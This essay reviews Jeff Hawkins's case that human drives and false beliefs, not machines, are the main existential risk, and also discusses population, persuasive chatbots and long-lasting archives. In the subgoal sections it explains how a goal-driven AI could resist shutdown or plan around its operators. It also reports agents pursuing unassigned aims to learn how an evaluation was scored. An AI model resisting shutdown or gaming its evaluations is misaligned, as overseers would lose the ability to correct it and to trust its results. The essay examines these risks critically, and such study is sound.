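# Jeff Hawkins on the human brain as an existential risk

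## Why does Hawkins locate the danger in people and not in machines?

Jeff Hawkins is an American computer engineer and brain theorist. He founded Palm Computing in 1992 and designed the PalmPilot, an early hand-held computer, and the Treo, an early smartphone, but he regarded that career as temporary. In 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, and about three years later he and several colleagues started Numenta, a research company that studies how the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, produces intelligence. He presented the results for general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The Thousand Brains Theory holds that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 small columns, that each column learns its own models of things, and that what a person perceives is the consensus the columns reach by voting.

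In the book, Hawkins argues that the human brain poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. The brain is intelligent enough to build things like nuclear weapons, but it still has the drives of an animal that had no such weapons. Unlike many writers on the subject, who worry that intelligent machines will escape human control, Hawkins thinks these machines are harmless on their own. Both of his claims rest on his division of the brain into two parts.

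### The old brain and the neocortex

In Chapter 1, Hawkins describes how evolution built the brain by adding new parts over older ones. The older parts stayed because an animal still has to breathe, eat and mate, however clever it becomes. Hawkins calls everything outside the neocortex the old brain. It makes up about 30 percent of the human brain's volume and contains dozens of organs with different functions. The brain stem, for example, runs breathing and digestion, while parts of the amygdala produce different kinds of aggression. The neocortex makes up the other 70 percent. Spread flat, it would be about the size of a large dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick. Its circuitry looks much the same in areas that handle vision, touch or language.

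According to Hawkins, no cell in the neocortex connects directly to a muscle. The neocortex can act only by sending signals to older brain regions, which can override it. A person can decide to hold their breath, but the brain stem restarts breathing once it detects a shortage of oxygen. Hawkins sees the same conflict when someone eats cake despite knowing they shouldn't.

The neocortex learns a world model, a representation of what exists and how it behaves. It learns through movement. When the eyes, fingers or whole body move, the senses receive new input, and the neocortex compares that input with what its model predicted. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview from August 2021, Hawkins gave the example of a water bottle he had never handled before. He still expected the cap to turn a certain way and to make a small noise as the plastic came apart. He would have been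 surprised if it had turned the other way, and this kind of surprise is a prediction error. According to chapter 12, a prediction error sets off a burst of activity in the neocortex, attention goes to the input that caused it, and the neocortex relearns that part of the model.

This cycle does not determine what the animal wants. Hawkins compares the world model to a map, which a general can use to surround an army or a trader can use to reach a market. In chapter 10 he imagines a person whose old brain makes them hungry. The neocortex finds two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. Because the old brain associates tigers with danger, the person becomes afraid and drops the plan to cross the field.

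### Replication, motivation and intelligence

In Chapter 11, Hawkins applies this picture to machines and argues that warnings about AI conflate three separable properties: replication, motivation and intelligence. Of these, he fears self-replication, the ability of a thing to copy itself without help. A virus could kill everyone without having a brain, and he thinks anyone who wanted to exterminate humanity would do better to design a pathogen than a robot. In living things, motivation arose from replication, because animals with certain drives left more offspring. A machine that neither copies itself nor evolves has no such history, and Hawkins sees no reason it would suddenly want to dominate anyone. Intelligence is only the ability to learn a model of the world, and he calls it "the most benign" of the three.

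Hawkins thinks AI is dangerous in human hands. He mentions propaganda, political control and autonomous weapons deployed by the tens of thousands, and he wants enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. He claims only that people who misuse AI would probably be unable to kill everybody, and that the machines will not decide to do it themselves.

Hawkins also rejects the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which machines design better machines at an increasing pace until people can no longer follow. Silicon can switch almost a million times faster than a neuron, but most knowledge comes from contact with the world. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and watch for years before they could describe planets around other stars. Laboratory rats don't learn faster when the scientist thinks faster. He makes an exception for mathematics, which is mostly thinking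 and writing, so a machine might do some of the work a million times faster. This is a good argument against sudden omniscience, but it is less useful for judging how much harm a machine could do at lower speeds. Hawkins expects robots to prepare Mars for settlers several times faster than people could, and even that might be hard to supervise.

### The subgoal objection

Hawkins debated these views with the author Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, in the episode *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, Harris argued that machines will think so much faster than people that even their makers won't understand what goes on inside them, so there are countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins answered that worried people confuse intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and each other.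 A little later, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was describing something he understood and was building.

A more precise objection relies on a premise Hawkins accepts rather than on intuitions about alien minds. In chapter 10, he says that a useful machine must have goals, since construction robots sent to Mars would be no use if they just lay in the sun charging their batteries. But almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish the job. It often has reason to seek more energy, money or computing power too, because these would help it do the job better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It could resist being switched off without fearing death, as long as it could predict that being off would stop it fetching the coffee.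 Nate Soares said on Making Sense (2025) that "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," when Harris returned to the subject with him and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both guests argue that superintelligent AI would end humanity.

The tiger example shows how this could happen inside a machine of the kind Hawkins describes. Hunger set the goal, but the neocortex came up with the river, which no drive had specified. A world model that includes tigers can also include human operators, and a planner that finds a way around the tigers can look for a way around the operators. A world model has no goals of its own, but the danger begins when somebody gives it one, as Hawkins agrees somebody must.

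Hawkins replies that designers choose a machine's motivations. In chapter 11, he asks why anyone would build a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones. He compares it to a self-driving car that takes a destination, then locks the doors and disconnects the brake pedal. This seems a fair description of ordinary engineering. His own car ignores his foot and brakes when he is about to hit something, because engineers designed it to. But Hawkins assumes that engineers can specify a motivation and install it. Yudkowsky disputed this on Making Sense, saying that the makers of current AI do not write each line of code knowing what it means and that the process is "a little bit more like growing an organism." If that is right, developers choose a training method and find out afterwards which motivations it produced.

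Hawkins says that people could stop a machine with a harmful goal unless it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport, and that no machine will have such control unless people hand it over. Societies require several people to launch a nuclear missile for the same reason. This reply assumes that people are prudent, but the final part of his book argues that they are not. Hawkins also told Harris that people could put bad things into computers "but we don't do that." *Nothing to worry about in AGI* raises a similar doubt about this remark, since such norms can fall away.

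Lex Fridman, the host of the 2021 interview, argued that the better machines become, the more money there is in letting them run the factories that make more machines. Hawkins answered that society would have to regulate this, and that nobody in the next hundred years would build a factory that could make more factories, starting with mining the raw materials. That may be right about hardware. Software is much easier to copy, and chapter 10 presents this as an advantage because engineers can train one robot for years and then transfer what it has learned to a dozen others. A machine that could start such a transfer by itself, on existing computers, would come close to what Hawkins fears most without needing a factory.

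Hawkins also answers a historical comparison that people who fear AI often make, to indigenous peoples who felt secure until strangers arrived with better weapons. He accepts that some machines will be smarter and faster than humans, but he says the comparison fails because the invaders were driven by greed, fame and a desire for dominance, which are old-brain drives. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did directly, and bacteria have no intelligence. The point about disease supports his view that replication can kill without intelligence. It doesn't show that a capable machine with a goal is harmless, and the pathogens crossed the ocean in ships that intelligent people had built. Intruders who only wanted farmland, and had no wish to dominate, would also have displaced the people living on it. According to the subgoal argument, a machine would also want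 resources, so its lack of greed is less reassuring than Hawkins suggests.

### Evidence from present-day AI

When Hawkins wrote the book, there was little evidence to test these claims against. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents had pursued aims nobody had assigned to them, mainly, it seemed, to learn how an evaluation was scored. This looks much like a subgoal, since knowing how the scoring works can help an agent score better. Hawkins writes in Chapter 11 that machines will not develop misaligned goals unless people "go to great lengths" to make them capable of it, but nobody had set out to make these agents capable of it.

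The test is indirect, though, because the agents were language models, which learn largely from human writing. Hawkins has in mind a machine modelled on the neocortex that learns by exploring the world through movable sensors and has a separate mechanism for goals, designed by engineers. A defender could say that language models absorb human motives from human prose, and that a machine built his way would not. Hawkins could also deny that the agents are intelligent. Kirkus Reviews (2020) quotes his sentence "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent." But if machines that lack intelligence in his sense can still pursue aims of their own, the benign character of intelligence is weak evidence that AI is safe.

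Later results also count against his judgement of language models. Sima interviewed him for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News when ChatGPT was new, in *AI will not destroy humanity*. Hawkins said that ChatGPT "will forever be limited in what it can do" without a way to move and interact with the world, and that a chatbot can only play back text based on what humans have written. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal version of its language model Claude had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long it takes to solve a certain kind of logic problem. Claude could not have played back a human solution, because there was none. OpenAI refuted the same conjecture that month with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist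 Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

Hawkins exempted mathematics from his speed limit, so the result doesn't affect his point about telescopes and rats. It does suggest that he underrated what a system without a body can learn. In the same interview, he told Sima that AI "will not turn on us" and referred readers to the book for his reasons. Those reasons depend on the same account of intelligence, so they deserve somewhat less confidence than he gives them.

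### Is there an old brain?

The claim that the danger lies in people depends on the anatomy in chapter 1, which specialists in brain evolution reject. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen (2020) criticise the belief that evolution laid newer brain structures over older ones and that the newer layers brought complex thought. They write that neurobiologists gave up this belief long ago, although psychology textbooks still teach it. Vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, which grew and changed differently in different lineages. Hawkins describes a crocodile's brain as roughly a human brain "without a proper neocortex", but crocodiles have a pallium, the region from which the neocortex developed in mammals.

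Hawkins also divides the work between the old brain and the neocortex too neatly. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus all belong to what he calls the old brain, and all contribute to thinking or learning. In his own theory, the old brain makes maps as well as supplying drives. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it keeps track of where the body is in a room, and that the neocortex applies the same mechanism to fingers, objects and eventually abstract ideas. He also allows in chapter 10 that not all human goals come from the old brain, since people learn some from their society, such as what counts as a successful life.

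Much of Hawkins's argument doesn't depend on the brain having layers. Even if "old brain" is only a label for drives that evolution shaped, wherever in the brain they arise, people still crave food, sex and status, act on fear and anger against their better judgement, and can use powerful technologies to serve those feelings. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar division, taken from the researcher Steven Byrnes. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the hippocampus, can learn almost anything. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes sorts brain regions by function, so it doesn't matter which evolved first.

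On this reading, Hawkins can no longer describe the brain as a rational new part at war with a brutish old one. He acknowledged to Fridman that care for children and affection for other people are evolved drives too, so he needs a further argument to show which drives endanger a civilisation, and under what conditions. The reading also gives him less reason to be reassured about machines. A machine with goals needs its own steering subsystem, and someone has to work out what to put in it so that the learner ends up with the goals its makers intended. Hawkins treats this as ordinary product design, while Byrnes considers it a research problem.

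## How could evolved drives and false beliefs destroy a civilisation?

In Chapter 13, Hawkins gives two reasons why he thinks human intelligence is dangerous and machine intelligence is not. People still have drives that evolved for short-term survival and reproduction, and they now act on those drives with technologies that can alter the whole planet. People can also hold false beliefs about basic facts, and may act on those beliefs when they use the same technologies.

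Evolved drives and false beliefs did not threaten humanity as a whole in the past. Hawkins imagines one tribe killing every member of another to take its land. The losers die out, but the winners live on, and most of the world is unaffected. He counts such violence as a successful adaptation, along with stealing, rape and caring for children, because all of them helped some people leave more descendants. But weapons can now reach far more people. In the introduction to part three, he writes that nuclear weapons and gene editing could allow a small number of people to kill billions.

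### Population growth as a test case

Hawkins's main example is population growth. He treats it as one of two causes of climate change, along with the amount of pollution each person creates. The world's population grew from about three billion in 1960 to nearly eight billion when he wrote the book. He thinks almost everyone would agree that the planet would be better off with fewer people, so he asks why the number kept rising.

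Hawkins argues that genes that lead to large families spread despite the misery they cause. A family that has more children than it can feed will lose some of them in bad years, but more will survive in good years. The neocortex can predict where endless population growth leads, but Hawkins thinks the old brain usually overrides this knowledge, as with the cake. Instead of having fewer children, people used their intelligence to grow and ship more food, which reduced famine while the population almost tripled. He is certain that either growth will stop or there will be great suffering.

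Hawkins sees birth control as a way out. People evolved a desire for sex, which was enough to produce children before contraception was invented. Couples who use contraception can satisfy that desire without having another child, so they don't have to overcome an instinct. He therefore wants every woman to have the means to control her own fertility and the freedom to use them.

The demographic record supports this remedy better than his diagnosis. In 1960, women had about five children on average. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the average fell to 3.3 by 1990 and is now 2.3. In more than half of all countries it is below 2.1, roughly the level needed for a generation to replace itself. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then shrink slightly. *World Population Prospects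 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak sooner, in 2056, in a paper described by Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the maximum at nine billion, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News in *Global fertility may fall below replacement for the first time in 2026* (2026). The outlet also reports that they found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any.

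A population can grow while families shrink, because growth also depends on how many children survive. Suppose women have six children each and half of the children die young. Three survive to replace two parents, so each generation is 50% larger than the last. If women then have only four children but nearly all live, each generation is nearly twice as large as the last. Something like this happened in much of the world. Hawkins writes that people doubled their life expectancy in a couple of hundred years. They did it through medicine, sanitation and farming, which he would credit to the neocortex. The population also keeps rising for decades after fertility falls, because the large generations already born have children of their own.

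The UN Population Division still calls high fertility the major driver of population growth in the countries where it persists. But Hawkins concedes that many people are so poor that they rely on having children to survive, and these parents may be thinking ahead carefully.

He is also inconsistent about which desires people inherited, saying in one place that the old brain wants children and in another that it wants sex. If people had an overwhelming desire for as many children as possible, contraception would make little difference, because they wouldn't use it. The fall in births suggests that people had been having children mostly because they wanted sex. That fall is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the old brain "almost always wins."

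Pollution per person might have been a stronger example, though Hawkins says little about it. People want comfort, travel and status now, while most of the damage comes later and falls on others. Even here, short-sighted drives are only part of the explanation. A government that understands climate change may still put off cutting emissions, because its own country pays for the cuts and the whole world shares the benefit. Hawkins blames the old brain for the failure to eliminate nuclear weapons, but even a calm, well-informed leader may keep them because a rival has them.

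### How false beliefs survive

In Hawkins's theory, false beliefs come from the neocortex, not the old brain. They form when the neocortex's world model includes something that doesn't exist in the physical world. His simplest example, in Chapter 12, is the phantom limb. After an arm is amputated, the columns that modelled it remain, so the patient still feels the arm, sometimes with an itch or pain. The feeling typically fades over a few months as the brain corrects its model. Prediction errors normally drive this correction, and Hawkins thinks a brain left to itself would keep making its model more accurate.

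Hawkins gives three conditions under which a false belief goes uncorrected. The belief is about something people can't observe directly, so they depend on what others tell them. They have a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. And the belief is viral, meaning it leads people to act in ways that spread it.

Language makes the first condition very common. Before people could speak, they knew only about places they had been and things they had encountered. Hawkins has never been to Havana but believes it exists because people he trusts say they have visited it. He also imagines a traveller who lies about dangerous animals beyond a mountain to keep something valuable there. Listeners who never cross the mountain won't get the prediction error that would expose the lie.

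A viral belief needn't be false. Hawkins believes that every child deserves a good education, and if schools teach this, more people will believe it. The opposing view, that only some children deserve one, can spread in the same way.

Hawkins invents a history book full of errors to show how a belief can be both viral and false. The book opens with a claim that everything in it is true and instructions to ignore any evidence against it, help other believers, tell everyone about the book, and banish or kill those who refuse to believe. Believers who help each other are likely to have more surviving children, who grow up with the book. Hawkins then imagines a new edition with added instructions for women to have as many children as possible and keep them away from schools where they might hear the book criticised. This edition gains believers faster and eventually replaces the old one. He treats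 the instructions as memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for pieces of culture that replicate and evolve as genes do.

The book shows that a belief can thrive for reasons unrelated to its truth. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since Hawkins wrote the instructions to produce the result. Real beliefs are harder to classify as viral or not. Hawkins says that belief in a flat Earth isn't viral, because it depends on trusting only one's own experience. But he also says that people can protect such beliefs by choosing which internet videos to watch. Other people make those videos, so the beliefs don't seem to depend on personal experience alone.

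### Climate denial and the afterlife

Climate denial fits the three conditions well. Nobody can directly observe the global climate, and local weather has always varied. People whose businesses would suffer from climate policy have a motive to say that scientists invent data to get funding. Anyone who thinks the policies are a plot against personal freedom will feel obliged to warn others. Hawkins says deniers are likely to change their minds after living through extreme weather or a flood. His theory predicts this, because they have then experienced some of the evidence themselves.

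Hawkins considers only some harmful false beliefs existential threats. The belief that vaccines cause autism meets all three conditions and can lead to children's deaths, but it couldn't end humanity. He thinks belief in an afterlife can be an existential threat when someone values the afterlife above the present life. On its own the belief is harmless, and belief in reincarnation may make people more considerate. At the extreme, though, believers may think that destroying several cities, or the whole Earth, will help them reach the afterlife. In the past they might have burned one or two cities, but today they could start a nuclear war.

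Belief in an afterlife is more accurately called unsupported than false. Hawkins concedes that no scientific study shows there is no afterlife, and that the arguments against it rest mostly on a lack of evidence. In chapter 12 he calls beliefs that are both viral and "demonstrably false" the most troublesome kind, but nobody can demonstrate that this one is false. His broader definition of a false belief, as a belief in something that doesn't exist in the physical world, doesn't show that it is false either. Many believers never claimed that the afterlife was part of the physical world, so applying the definition to them would assume that only physical things are real.

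This correction does little to weaken Hawkins's argument, because the danger lies mainly in how highly a believer values the afterlife compared with billions of lives. Someone could value a nation or a revolution just as highly, and nations do exist. People may also falsely believe that they have enemies and that killing them is righteous, while inherited drives such as anger, fear and loyalty to a group make them willing to act on that belief. Hawkins says in his opening chapter that the threat comes from false beliefs combined with primitive emotions.

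### Would teaching children about the brain help?

In *Final Thoughts*, Hawkins asks that everyone learn how their brain works, just as they learn that the Earth orbits the Sun. Children would learn that the neocortex builds a model of the world, that older parts of the brain can take control, and that some false beliefs are viral. They would also need the habit of looking for evidence against their own beliefs, which he considers the only known way to tell truth from falsehood. On the podcast Remarkable People, he told Guy Kawasaki, an author and former Apple marketer, that people who understood this might question themselves before dismissing each other.

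A story from the same interview gives some reason to doubt that learning about the brain helps. Hawkins told Kawasaki about a man who had read about the brain with enthusiasm and sent him several emails calling his research the most important work in science. Two weeks later the man learned that Hawkins wasn't religious, and wrote that he took it all back.

Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested it in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) by showing 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream.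 On handguns, they were much more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, so skill with numbers widened the gap between the two sides. This would be a problem for Hawkins, since better reasoning might only make people better at defending what they already believe. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans, so the fear that education will backfire has weaker support than Kahan's result suggests.

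Experiments on conspiracy theories are more encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. An AI model then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why this works. They ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange. In the first, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when they told participants it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of its replies. In the second, a single message written for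 the individual also reduced belief. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

These results support Hawkins's view that contrary evidence can repair a model. They also suggest that many believers are less closed to evidence than his second condition implies, and that nobody had answered their particular reasons for believing. But participants changed their minds because they received relevant facts, not because anyone taught them how brains form beliefs. They had also agreed to take part in a study and lost nothing by changing their answers, whereas a reader of Hawkins's history book would risk banishment or death.

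Social influences on belief matter in milder cases too. *The neuroscience of false beliefs*, a chapter in a report on climate misinformation, describes evidence that people rate a statement as truer when more people have "liked" it. A child who learns in class that popularity isn't proof may still want to agree with friends.

Hawkins also overstates the value of doubt. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the world might be better if everyone knew to be sceptical of every belief. But the flat-Earth believers he describes are already sceptical of photographs, explorers and the Moon landings. Their mistake is to distrust nearly all testimony, whereas Hawkins rightly trusts what people tell him about Havana. Children would need to learn to judge which sources deserve trust.

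Some lessons of this kind do seem to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a brief lesson about AI, which resembles what Hawkins proposes but covers a much narrower subject. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label did little. In the conspiracy experiments, a similar warning didn't stop the evidence from persuading people. Perhaps people who know that someone is trying to persuade them become more careful but still respond to facts, which is the attitude Hawkins hopes to teach. The two experiments differed too much for us to be sure.

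### What persuasive machines add

The viral beliefs Hawkins describes need human believers to pass them on. A chatbot can argue for a false belief to millions of people at once without holding it, so the belief can spread even if it doesn't tell believers to pass it on. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

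The conspiracy experiments suggest that facts are what persuade people, but persuasive claims aren't always true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A person who can't check a claim may respond to an invented fact just as they would to a real one.

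People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can look for opposing arguments, so Hawkins's lessons might help them. They would have less reason to look if the chatbot's purpose were hidden. But all these experiments measured opinions or donations, and changing your mind about a policy is very different from becoming willing to destroy cities.

### Are these dangers existential?

Hawkins doesn't consistently distinguish existential risks, which could end humanity or prevent it from ever recovering, from risks that are terrible but not existential. Early in Chapter 13, he writes that people debate whether nuclear weapons and climate change are existential threats, and says only that both could cause great suffering. Later in the chapter, he hopes it is "obvious" why climate change is an existential risk. He points to Mars, which was once more like Earth and is now a desert. But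 Mars lost most of its atmosphere to space, and burning fossil fuels won't cause Earth to lose its atmosphere.

Hawkins is also inconsistent about human resilience, which he uses to dismiss the danger from machines but ignores when he discusses the danger from people. When Fridman asked him about AI, he said that humans are very good at surviving and that killing off the human race would be "very, very difficult." If so, a nuclear war or a hotter climate would also be unlikely to kill everyone, since either would leave survivors in many places. Yet later in the interview he said that everything could end tomorrow if terrorists got nuclear bombs.

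Engineered viruses are the exception, and they fit Hawkins's theory best. He told Fridman that many people could soon be able to make a virus that would wipe out humanity. Because a virus copies itself, its makers wouldn't have to reach every survivor. A small group with a false belief and a laboratory could more plausibly cause extinction than population growth could, but Chapter 13 gives far more space to population and climate.

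Others rank the dangers differently from Hawkins, who concludes that the old brain and false beliefs together are a far greater risk than AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse, within a century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The table gives each group's median answer.

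| Cause | Ord | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord also put the risk from climate change at 0.1 percent. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions, and the experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of 100 about pathogens. But Ord, the experts, and the superforecasters, who were the least worried overall, all considered AI more dangerous than nuclear war.

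Hawkins could answer that these estimates sort risks by technology, while he looks for their causes in human behaviour. Greed or rivalry might lead a company to release a dangerous machine, just as fear might lead a government to launch a missile. Some of the risk listed under AI would then come from the human weaknesses he describes. That answer would extend his account to more risks, but it would also mean that he can't treat the danger from people as a reason to worry less about machines.

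## How would Hawkins preserve a record of humanity?

Hawkins is fairly optimistic that people can avoid destroying themselves soon, but he wants a plan in case they don't. In chapter 15 he compares it to estate planning. The heirs would be nonhuman, perhaps an intelligent species that evolves on Earth after people have gone, or beings from elsewhere in the galaxy.

Dinosaurs lived for about 160 million years, and Hawkins points out that nothing in the universe would know about them if people hadn't found their remains. He writes that "being lost forever is the same as never existing." Calum Chace, a writer on AI who reviewed the book, calls this view extreme because it implies that the dinosaurs would never have existed if no one had discovered them. The plan doesn't depend on such a strong claim, since a record of what people knew, and of what killed them, could be useful to whoever found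 it.

In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, a version of the chapter for the magazine Noema, Hawkins proposes putting an archive of human knowledge in orbit around the Sun and creating a signal, visible from other stars, that shows people once lived here.

### An archive in orbit

Hawkins expects nearly every document, film and recording to disappear within about a million years of human extinction. He imagines another species becoming intelligent 50 million years from now and struggling to reconstruct human history from a few buried cities. To help such a species, he would put several satellites into orbit around the Sun and send them copies of a source such as Wikipedia, every day if possible. Because the copying would be automatic, the archive would cover events up to the point where society began to fail. The satellites would accept new data but not allow anything to be erased. Their electronics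 would soon stop working, so the species that found them would have to bring one home and extract the data itself.

Hawkins would keep the archive off Earth because a single catastrophe could destroy part of the planet, and because little on its surface stays intact for millions of years. He also thinks satellites would be easy to discover but hard to damage.

Orbits around the Sun are also risky. In *The random walk of cars and their collision probabilities with planets*, Rein, Tamayo and Vokrouhlický (2018) simulated the future of the Tesla that SpaceX launched that February. The car's path crosses Earth's orbit, and repeated close encounters with Earth make it unpredictable after a few centuries, so the researchers ran 240 slightly different versions. In about half of them, the car hit Earth, Venus or the Sun within roughly 15 million years. If that rate continued, only about 10 percent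 of satellites on similar orbits would last for Hawkins's 50 million years. With ten satellites, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65 percent, so his idea of using several helps a lot, though choosing orbits that stay clear of the planets would help more.

Finding an old satellite could be harder than making one that lasts. Hawkins says that if an earlier species had left such satellites, people would have found them by now and brought them back. But he also says that nobody is likely to find the Voyager probes, because they are tiny and space is vast. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki (2026) considers how a dead object in the Solar System might be detected by the sunlight it reflects. A flat mirror of only 100 square centimetres could be visible from as far away as the Sun, but only when it pointed the right way, and the chance of catching it in a single snapshot of the whole sky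 is about five in a million. A mirror that spins very fast would need an area of at least 30 square metres to be visible. An earlier species' satellites could therefore easily still be out there without anyone having found them.

The archive also needs a material that lasts. Magnetic tapes and hard drives degrade within years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). The same article describes Microsoft's Project Silica, which uses lasers to write data into glass that could keep it for more than 10,000 years. Microsoft Research reports that the method now works in the ordinary borosilicate glass used for cookware. The project's director, Richard Black, announced in *Project Silica* in March 2026 that the research phase was complete. The technology isn't yet a commercial product, and DSHR's Blog (2026) describes its chances of affecting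 the storage market as "Not great, but better than its competitors."

Hawkins wants a record that nobody can erase, and glass meets that requirement, but 10,000 years is far short of 50 million. The 10,000-year figure is a minimum, and glass might last much longer in space, though no one has shown that it would last 5,000 times longer. Daily updates would also be awkward, since each satellite would have to carry blank glass and a working laser to write on it.

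Existing archives avoid this problem by never changing after launch. The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit, has been sending them into space since before Hawkins's book came out. Its *Our Missions* lists a small library containing Isaac Asimov's Foundation trilogy. The library went up on the same rocket as the Tesla, and *Our Missions* estimates that it will stay in orbit for 30 million years. Based on the car's estimated half-life, the chance of it lasting that long is only about one in four.

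The foundation sent its later archives to the Moon. In 2019, the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed there carrying a 30-million-page library, which the foundation believes is intact. A second library held over 60 million pages, according to Arch Mission Foundation's *THE LUNAR LIBRARY II (ASTROBOTIC, 2024)*, but it never arrived because its lander leaked fuel and burned up in Earth's atmosphere. Weeks later, another archive reached the Moon's south polar region, Nova Spivack announced in *The Lunar Library has Landed on the Moon*.

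The closest match to Hawkins's proposal landed on the Moon on 2 March 2025. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *THE Pyramid LIBRARY (Firefly, 2025)*, a hand-sized pyramid on the Blue Ghost lander contains all of English Wikipedia, encoded in DNA, with a primer to help finders decode it. The primer improves on Hawkins's proposal, which says little about how a different species would learn to read the archive. The Moon is also a sensible place for it, since it has no weather and any species on Earth with telescopes would study it. But this copy of Wikipedia stops before 2025, so it won't explain why civilisation collapsed if that happens later.

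### Why the signal must outlast its senders

An archive near the Sun is no use to beings around other stars who don't know to look for it. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly looks for radio signals, which need someone to keep a transmitter running. Hawkins doubts that antennas and electronics would work for even a hundred years without maintenance.

He explains why this matters with an analogy. Fifty people come to an evening party, each at a random time. If each stays for only a minute, almost everyone finds an empty room and concludes that nobody else came, but if they stay for an hour or two, they meet. Hawkins supposes that the Milky Way has been able to support intelligent life for ten billion years. If that span were a six-hour party, a technological species that lasted 10,000 years would stay for about a fiftieth of a second.

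The reasoning fits in a short formula. Suppose N civilisations arise at random times over a period of T years, and each lasts L years. Each is present for a fraction L/T of the period, so the average number present at once is

N × L / T

If 10,000 civilisations each lasted 10,000 years over a period of ten billion years, an average of 0.01 would exist at any moment, and the galaxy would have none 99 percent of the time. But if each left behind a signal that lasted a billion years, about 1,000 signals would be running at any moment. Hawkins calls such a signal a calling card left at the party.

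The result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows. The book says about 40 billion planets in the Milky Way could support life, while the Noema version says 300 million. Hawkins also suggests that advanced life may have arisen millions of times, but still expects people to find no one to talk to. If five million civilisations arose in total, though, about five would exist at once, even without long-lasting signals. They would probably be tens of thousands of light years apart and each would last only 10,000 years, so they could hardly hold a conversation, but one might detect another's old broadcasts.

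### Could anyone build it?

Hawkins wants a signal that is strong, visible from many directions and obviously artificial, and that runs for millions of years without help. Astronomers find most planets around other stars by looking for transits, in which a planet passes in front of its star and dims it slightly. Hawkins suggests using the same effect by putting objects into orbit that dim the Sun in a pattern nature wouldn't produce. He told Fridman that the pattern might even represent the digits of pi.

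Chace didn't know whether the idea was original. The French astronomer Luc Arnold had proposed it in 2005, in *Transit Lightcurve Signatures of Artificial Objects*. One of his examples uses eleven objects that cross the star in groups of one, two, three and five, the kind of sequence a distant astronomer would notice. In *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances* (2013), he added that a civilisation could use such transits to leave a deliberate trace that outlasts it, which is also Hawkins's purpose.

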